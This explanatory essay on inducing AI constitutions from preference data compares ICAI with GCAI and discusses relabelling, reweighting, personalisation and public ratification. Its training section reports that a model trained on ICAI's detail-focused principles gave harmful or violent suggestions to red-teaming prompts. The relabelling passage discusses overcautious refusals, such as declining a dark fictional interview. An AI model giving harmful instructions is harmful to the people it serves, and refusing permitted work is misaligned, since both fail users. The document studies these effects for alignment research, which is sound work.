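Trying to correct the model's bias by telling it to vote as a member of a particular group may make the bias worse. When Occhipinti and colleagues asked instruction-trained models to judge offensiveness as a Black annotator, the models' ratings rose by 0.080 on a scale from 0 to 1. Black annotators' real ratings were only 0.052 above the overall average, and the models matched them less well than with no description. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, found that when such descriptions helped at all, they usually worked best with one to three characteristics, and that adding every available characteristic reduced agreement. The personas that debate reasons in Democratic ICAI could have the same weakness, since a persona may contribute a stereotype instead of a reason that anyone in the group would give.

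### Checks that anyone can run

The most direct check is to change the annotators and the voting model one at a time. The table shows invented scores for one principle on the same pairs.

| Labels from | Votes from model X | Votes from model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 120 | 60 |
| Pool 2 | 40 | −20 |

Changing the annotator pool lowers the score by 80 whichever model votes, so that difference is inherited from the annotators. Changing the model lowers it by 60 whichever pool supplied the labels, so that difference comes from the model. An auditor with only one pool can still change the model to find out which principles depend on it. Clifford and colleagues put the cost of all the experiments in their paper at about $250, so a few extra runs are affordable. But models can share a bias. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all favoured concrete structures more than people do, so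 a principle that persists across models may still come from the models rather than the annotators.

Reversing the labels helps to separate the constitution's contribution from the judge's own preferences. If the new constitution is as accurate on the reversed labels as the old one was on the originals, and the judge follows it equally often, the two reconstruction scores average

$$\frac{R_{\text{original}} + R_{\text{reversed}}}{2} = ka + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

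The judge's own agreement with the labels, $d$, cancels out. In the earlier example, the scores would be 67% and 39%, averaging 53%, so the principles would beat guessing by only three points. GPT-4o's scores on the original and reversed AlpacaEval labels average 67%, which is much more encouraging. However, a general tendency to reverse its usual choices may have inflated the second score.

An auditor can also reverse a principle and see whether the votes reverse with it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench dataset, reversing the criterion but keeping the conversations and responses the same. The judge should have changed its verdict every time, but did so in only 16.8% of cases with responses from Gemma and 32.2% with responses from LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been poor opposites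 despite a manual check. Even so, if a voting model usually gives the same answer to a principle and its opposite, its votes mostly reflect its own bias.

If annotators wrote down their reasons, a reader can compare these with the extracted principles. Bell and colleagues build their extraction method on such reasons. But people sometimes invent reasons afterwards. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) demonstrated this with 50 participants, who chose between AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice in 91% of these trials, and many praised the response they had rejected. One had chosen an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star", but then defended the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

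Wu showed participants only one response on the explanation page, which made the swap easier to miss. Some still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so written reasons can still be informative. The HelpSteer2 annotator who complained about "in English" at least identified a real difference between the two responses. To find out whether it affected the choice, researchers could delete those two words and ask new annotators to choose between the responses.

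## Using induced principles, and correcting them

When a developer uses an induced constitution to label new pairs, the preferences of a few hundred annotators can determine the outcome of thousands of comparisons that none of them saw. Researchers have tested or proposed several remedies, but each addresses only some of the points where bias enters, and most leave a developer or researcher to decide which preferences count as biases.

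### Reading and editing a constitution

Findeis and colleagues argue that an induced constitution can spread a dataset's biases to new labels, but that people can read and edit it, whereas a bias in a reward model is hard to see.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) provides some support for this. It turns a general-purpose constitution into a rubric, a list of criteria whose weights developers can adjust. In experiments with gender-biased preference labels, standard reward models reproduced most of the bias, while rubric-based rewards passed much less of it on to the trained model. A likely reason is that a rubric can reward only what its criteria describe. If none of them mentions gender, the bias can affect the reward only through a criterion that correlates with gender.

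An induced constitution has less of this protection because its criteria come from the labels themselves. If enough labels are gender-biased, they could produce a biased principle. An auditor would spot a principle that mentioned gender, but might well approve "select the more confident response" without noticing that it mostly favoured men.

Reward models have also become easier to correct. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses about 54,000 preference pairs to estimate how to edit a reward model for each of several attributes, and another 13,000 to choose the size of each edit. So a developer who wants to remove one particular bias no longer has to use a constitution. The remaining advantage of constitutions is that reading the principles can suggest a bias nobody had thought to look for.

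Editing the text may also achieve less than the editor expects, because Clifford and colleagues found that results also depend on the model that applies the principles. If a developer deletes "select the longer response", an LLM judge will use its own preferences in the affected pairs, and these may also favour length. Adding "select the shorter response" could overcorrect by penalising answers that need to be long. Findeis and colleagues propose generating new labels from an edited constitution, but leave testing this to future work.

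An editor can remove any bias that is visible in the wording, whatever its source, but will find it much harder to notice a missing principle. Findeis and colleagues advise users to check that a constitution fits "their own values" before using it. Each user then decides what counts as a bias, and one person's values replace those of the annotator pool. That may be an improvement, but it gives the people affected by the model no more say than before.

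### Starting from written reasons

Bell and colleagues try to extract better principles in the first place. Their method, grounded constitutional AI (GCAI), combines contextual principles, drawn from the reasons annotators gave for particular choices, with general principles, drawn from what people say they want from AI before they use it.

For the contextual principles, GPT-4.1-mini reads a HelpSteer2 annotator's written reasons and rewords them as a rule. With the "flurk" pair, it would work from the complaint about a dismissive tone instead of guessing from the label. The method then groups similar rules. ICAI fixes the number of groups in advance, but GCAI sets a threshold for similarity, so an unusual rule doesn't have to share a group with unrelated ones. A model summarises the five most central rules in each group, and the summaries go through a vote much like ICAI's. GCAI scores them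 differently, though:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct votes}}{\text{pairs covered} + 9}$$

The 9 in GCAI's formula keeps a principle that applies to only two or three pairs from scoring high by luck. Otherwise the score depends mostly on accuracy, which helps narrow principles. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, ICAI ranked "gives more detail", which was right in 504 of 900 pairs, above a principle that was right in 108 of 120. GCAI reverses that order, scoring them 0.55 and 0.84. The principle about comforting religious users, right in 28 of 30 pairs, would score 0.72 under GCAI, whereas ICAI would discard it for low coverage.

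The general principles come from PRISM's opening survey, where participants described how an AI system should behave whatever the task. GPT-4.1 splits each description into separate principles. For example, one participant wanted a friendly AI that never gave vile responses and remembered past conversations. The method then groups the principles by "proportionally fair clustering", which is meant to keep different groups' values represented. A group here is people who wrote similar things, whatever their demographics, and each cluster should represent at least three statements.

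The last step may undo some of that fairness. GCAI ranks the clusters by how close together their statements are, as a stand-in for consensus, and keeps only the top five. Three people who wrote almost the same sentence could outrank fifty who made the same point in different words. The constitution's other five principles are contextual.

For comparison, Bell and colleagues ran ICAI on the same HelpSteer2 data with the same proposing model. The table shows five of the ten principles from each constitution, shortened.

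| GCAI | ICAI |
|---|---|
| Give factual and accurate information | Address the question comprehensively and clearly |
| Avoid false or harmful information | Give a detailed, well-explained answer |
| Act impartially and ethically | Use paragraphs and elaboration |
| Be friendly, kind and respectful | Answer the specific request directly |
| Match the style and character requested | Give detailed content about the topic |

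About half of ICAI's principles ask for detail or elaboration in some form, and none of the ten mentions accuracy, safety or fairness.

### What people thought of the two lists

Bell and colleagues recruited 101 people through Prolific and showed 51 of them both GCAI's and ICAI's constitutions. For their own use, 41 preferred GCAI's and 10 preferred ICAI's. When asked which should govern AI for the US population, 40 chose GCAI's, 10 chose ICAI's and one had no preference.

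Participants also rated each constitution on three qualities. On moral grounding, 43 people rated GCAI's higher and two rated it lower. Its lead was smaller on whether a diverse community could accept the list, where 25 people rated it higher, 10 rated it lower and 16 rated the two equally. The paper reports this as a 71% win rate, which leaves out the ties.

Participants most often mentioned factual accuracy when explaining their choices. Bell and colleagues report that all 70 explanations citing safety, ethics or fairness as important came with a preference for GCAI, but their own table of themes allows at most 48 such explanations. In half of the 20 explanations favouring ICAI's list, participants said they expected it to produce more direct answers. In several others, they objected to the principles about tone, safety or fairness that GCAI had added.

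The other 50 participants rated six principles each, one at a time, without seeing either full list. The preference for GCAI disappeared. On a five-point scale, ICAI's principles averaged 4.57 for personal use and GCAI's 4.44, a difference that could easily be chance. ICAI's averages were slightly higher on all nine questions. Bell and colleagues count only the difference for fairness as statistically significant, but judging by their published margins of error, the difference on whether a principle resists distortion appears to be significant too.

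Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone objects to a principle favouring clear structure or detailed answers, and someone who sees only that principle can't tell that the full list omits harm. If so, an auditor who approves an induced constitution line by line will miss this kind of bias.

### What the trained models did

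The missing principles seem to have mattered in training. Bell and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on each constitution. A related model answered 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, criticised each answer against one randomly chosen principle and revised it. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on the revisions. It then produced two answers to each of 4,000 more such prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini chose the one that better fitted a random principle. The researchers used those choices to train Mistral-7B further with direct preference optimization.

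The two models performed almost identically on standard benchmarks. They scored 62.4% and 62.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and nearly the same on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. They differed much more when the researchers coded their responses to 100 red-teaming prompts, which are written to elicit harmful answers.

| Share of responses containing | GCAI model | ICAI model |
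|---|---|---|
| Harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| Attempts to reduce harm or redirect the user | 75% | 37% |
| Discriminatory content | 0% | 6% |
| False or misleading information | 0% | 7% |

With 100 responses from each model, the gap between 11% and 37% is far too large to be due to chance. However, the researchers coded the responses themselves. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the gap might be smaller on other kinds of request.

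The training procedure suggests why the ICAI model did worse. When both answers to a dangerous request comply to some extent, a judge told to prefer "a detailed, well-explained answer" will probably pick the one with more usable instructions. This could happen even if the annotators had no tolerance for violence, because they had judged mostly ordinary requests, where preferring detail was harmless. The written reasons in HelpSteer2 fit this account. Only 2.5% of them contained words related to safety and 0.7% contained words related to fairness, compared with 10.7% and 11.5% of the statements in PRISM's survey.

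### What the comparison leaves open

GCAI differs from ICAI in too many ways for this experiment to show that written reasons produce better principles. It also draws on a second dataset, whose contributors answered a different question. HelpSteer2's contractors explained why one response was better than another, while PRISM's participants described an ideal AI. GCAI's clustering, summaries and scoring also differ from ICAI's.

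The principles on harm and impartiality probably came from the PRISM survey, since those themes were so rare in the HelpSteer2 reasons. If so, the model is safer mostly because of the survey, and adding five survey principles to ICAI's list might have worked about as well. Testing that version and one that used only the written reasons would answer much of the question. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of principle should ideally come from the same population.

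The preference for GCAI's list may also depend on who was asked. This survey recruited through Prolific, as did PRISM, the source of half of GCAI's principles. The survey's respondents may therefore have resembled PRISM's participants more than they resembled HelpSteer2's annotators.

Written reasons mainly reduce the proposing model's guesswork, though people sometimes invent reasons after the fact. General statements can cover subjects that the prompts and responses never raised. But what PRISM's participants said they valued was only weakly related to what they said had influenced their choices, so a constitution built from such statements may describe the AI that people think they ought to want. Neither addition makes the pool of contributors more representative. The researchers also gave each source five of the ten places, and that decision affected the result as much as any label did.

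### Changing the labels

Developers can also correct the preference data before they extract principles or train a model. Movva and colleagues tried this with data from Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly disliked refusals. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs where the anti-refusal feature was strongest, then trained a small reward model on the result.

Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would give 25%. The paper's "+37%" is therefore a gain of 37 percentage points. Performance on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, didn't change measurably. The gain is impressive for so few changed labels, but the corrected reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot with it.

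The same correction changed Arena's ranking of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A shared dislike of refusals had apparently lowered cautious models' scores considerably.

Relabelling overrides the label itself, so it works whether a preference came from the annotators' values, their instructions or the setting. But it corrects only the feature someone has chosen. Arena's voters also disliked responses that avoided sexual content, and this effect remained when Movva and colleagues removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so flipping labels on refusals would probably not remove it.

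It might not change an induced constitution either. Movva and colleagues found an explicit refusal in 8.8% of Arena's pairs, just below ICAI's default minimum coverage of 10%. Their broader refusal feature, however, was active in 16%. So whether a principle about refusals could enter the constitution would depend on how widely the voting model applied it.

Movva and colleagues describe the votes against refusals as misaligned. Few people would disagree about some of their examples, but others are less clear. One user asked for a fictional interview with a plane-crash survivor whose remarks hint that she ate the other passengers. One model wrote it, another declined because the scene implied harmful acts, and the voter chose the interview. Many readers would call it dark comedy and side with the voter. This pair was among those where the feature was strongest, so the correction probably reversed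 its label and trained the reward model to favour the refusal. Reviewing the pairs before reversing their labels would catch some of these cases, but the reviewer would still be replacing the voter's judgement with their own.

Findeis and colleagues suggest a milder correction, which is to remove some of the pairs that support an unwanted principle or give more weight to pairs that contradict it. This avoids inventing a preference that nobody expressed. But it depends on the dataset containing enough contrary choices, and it may not if almost all the labellers share the bias.

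### Different rules for different people

Some of what people call bias is a real difference in taste that pooling has hidden. Movva and colleagues show how a developer might restore one such difference without personalising everything. They first fitted a shared model of preferences in Community Alignment, using people who had given relatively few labels. They then gave each of the more prolific annotators a personal adjustment, $\delta_a$, to the weight of a single feature:

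$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma\big(\alpha + (\beta + \delta_a) z + \gamma \ell\big)$$

As before, $z$ is the value of the feature and $\ell$ is the difference in length. The adjustment starts at zero and moves from there only as far as the person's own choices justify.

The feature was prose versus lists, on which annotators differed most. With 16 conversations from each person, the adjustment raised the AUC for predicting that person's other choices by up to 1.1%. This gain is small, though much of the remaining variation may depend on features the researchers deliberately left alone. When only a few conversations were available, choosing ones whose responses differed sharply in format helped.

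Movva and colleagues chose to personalise formatting, such as the use of bullet points, because it is low-risk, whereas personalising political or moral content could trap users in echo chambers. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves the developer to decide which differences are safe to respect, and it doesn't address the differences in values that make annotator pools controversial. A religious user who wants spiritual consolation, for example, still gets whatever the majority preferred.

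Separate constitutions for each group would go further by preventing a large group from outvoting a small one, but they would not resolve disagreement within each group. In the earlier example, 60% of group X and 45% of group Y prefer religious comfort. Giving each group its majority's choice would still leave more than 40% of people with the reply they like less.

Splitting the data also makes each constitution less reliable. Findeis and colleagues had only 30 pairs for one of their two PRISM groups and 80 for the other. A developer would also have to decide which groups deserve their own constitution and then assign users to those groups. Guessing a user's religion to choose how to console them could easily offend more people than it comforts.

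### Reweighting the annotators

Survey researchers have a standard answer to unrepresentative samples, which is to give more weight to people from under-represented groups. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapt it to training data. If group $s$ makes up a share $P_s$ of the target population and $S_s$ of the annotators, each of its labels gets the weight

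$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

Their method then copies labels in proportion to these weights.

Nobody appears to have tried this with induced principles, but it should be straightforward, since a principle's pooled score is already a weighted average of the groups' scores. In the earlier brevity example, group 1 supplied 30% of the labels and the principle scored −18. If group 1 makes up half the population, its labels get a weight of 1.67 and group 2's get 0.71. The score rises to 90, the same as with a balanced pool, and there is no need to rerun the voting model.

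Eckman and colleagues tested their version on 3,000 tweets with two equal groups of simulated annotators. One group was 5 to 30 percentage points more likely than the real annotators' average to call a tweet offensive, and the other was 5 to 30 points less likely. The balanced dataset had six labels per tweet from each group. The researchers removed three of the more sensitive group's six labels, then copied the remaining three to restore the balance, and trained a small language model on each version of the dataset.

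The unbalanced data made the model worse at estimating what share of people would find a tweet offensive, and its estimates got worse as the gap between the two types grew. Copying the labels fixed almost all of this. The accuracy of the model's yes-or-no answers hardly depended on which version of the data it trained on. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, copying labels helped only on tweets that people disagreed about.

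Constitutions might show a similar pattern. Reweighting the groups could add or remove principles with scores near the cutoff, but it would never remove one that most people in every group support.

The simulation favoured the method because group membership accounted for all of the difference between the two types of annotator. Eckman and colleagues note that weighting reduces bias only when the characteristics used are related to the labels. Real demographic characteristics are often only weakly related to them. The method also requires a record of who gave each label, which PRISM and Community Alignment have but HH-RLHF lacks.

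Reweighting can't recover the views of a group with no annotators. With very few, it turns individual quirks into apparent group preferences. If a group makes up 20% of the population but supplied 2% of the labels, each of its labels counts ten times, and those labels might all come from one or two people. Reweighting also doesn't change the prompts, responses or instructions. Someone has to choose the target population first, because the formula can't determine which one is right. A chatbot used worldwide would need quite different weights from one meant for American adults.

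### Asking the people affected

Bell and colleagues describe GCAI's constitutions as candidates only. The people who supplied the reasons and values never saw the resulting principles, so a high score doesn't mean that those people approve. Bell and colleagues argue that developers should have the relevant people discuss and ratify a constitution before training a model on it.

*Collective Constitutional AI* gives an idea of how a vote might work. A sample of 1,002 US adults proposed statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers used the votes to divide participants into two groups with different opinions, and scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

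$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This "group-aware consensus" had to reach about 0.72, which requires about 85% support in each group if both agree equally often. ICAI might include the brevity principle from the earlier example in a constitution induced from an evenly mixed pool. But if the two groups' figures, 80% and 35%, were rates of agreement, the principle's group-aware consensus would be only 0.28, too low for this rule. The rule prevents one group from imposing its taste on another, but it also excludes anything that matters a great deal to one group if the other opposes it.

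The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one produced by this process and the other written by Anthropic. The model trained on the public constitution had lower bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ, and the two models performed similarly in language and mathematics. The difference in bias was comparatively large for disability, and the public constitution, unlike Anthropic's, had a principle about accessibility for disabled people. This at least shows that changing the source of a constitution can change a measured bias.

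A vote like this can include people who never labelled anything, and voters can reject principles that a language model worded badly. Participants could also fill gaps by adding their own statements. But the researchers had considerable influence. They screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, removed statements they considered irrelevant or impossible to implement, merged similar ones and reworded the rest. They also set the threshold so that the list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's.

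Participants also voted on single statements rather than the finished list. In surveys by Bell and colleagues, people rated ICAI's principles highly one at a time, so a vote on each would probably have approved the whole list, even though it doesn't mention harm. To ratify an induced constitution, people would need to see the complete text, preferably next to an alternative and some examples of how a model trained on it behaves.

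Beltoft and colleagues propose a way to handle principles that people never agree on. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would keep the minority's wording beside the majority's, with equal standing and a record of who supported it. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and belongs to an identifiable group. A principle about religious consolation could then stay in the constitution in two versions, whereas ICAI would keep one or drop the subject.

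That would preserve information that pooling destroys, but it wouldn't determine what a model should do. Beltoft and colleagues leave this to developers, who might have the model present both positions, follow the majority version by default or refer the decision to a person. Their evidence so far comes from a simulation, in which the constitution stayed stable when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that 75% of the deliberative body acted in good faith. Real participants might sincerely disagree about which differences should count as contested. The procedure's designers also have to decide who takes part and how to resolve disagreements before any participant can authorise those choices.
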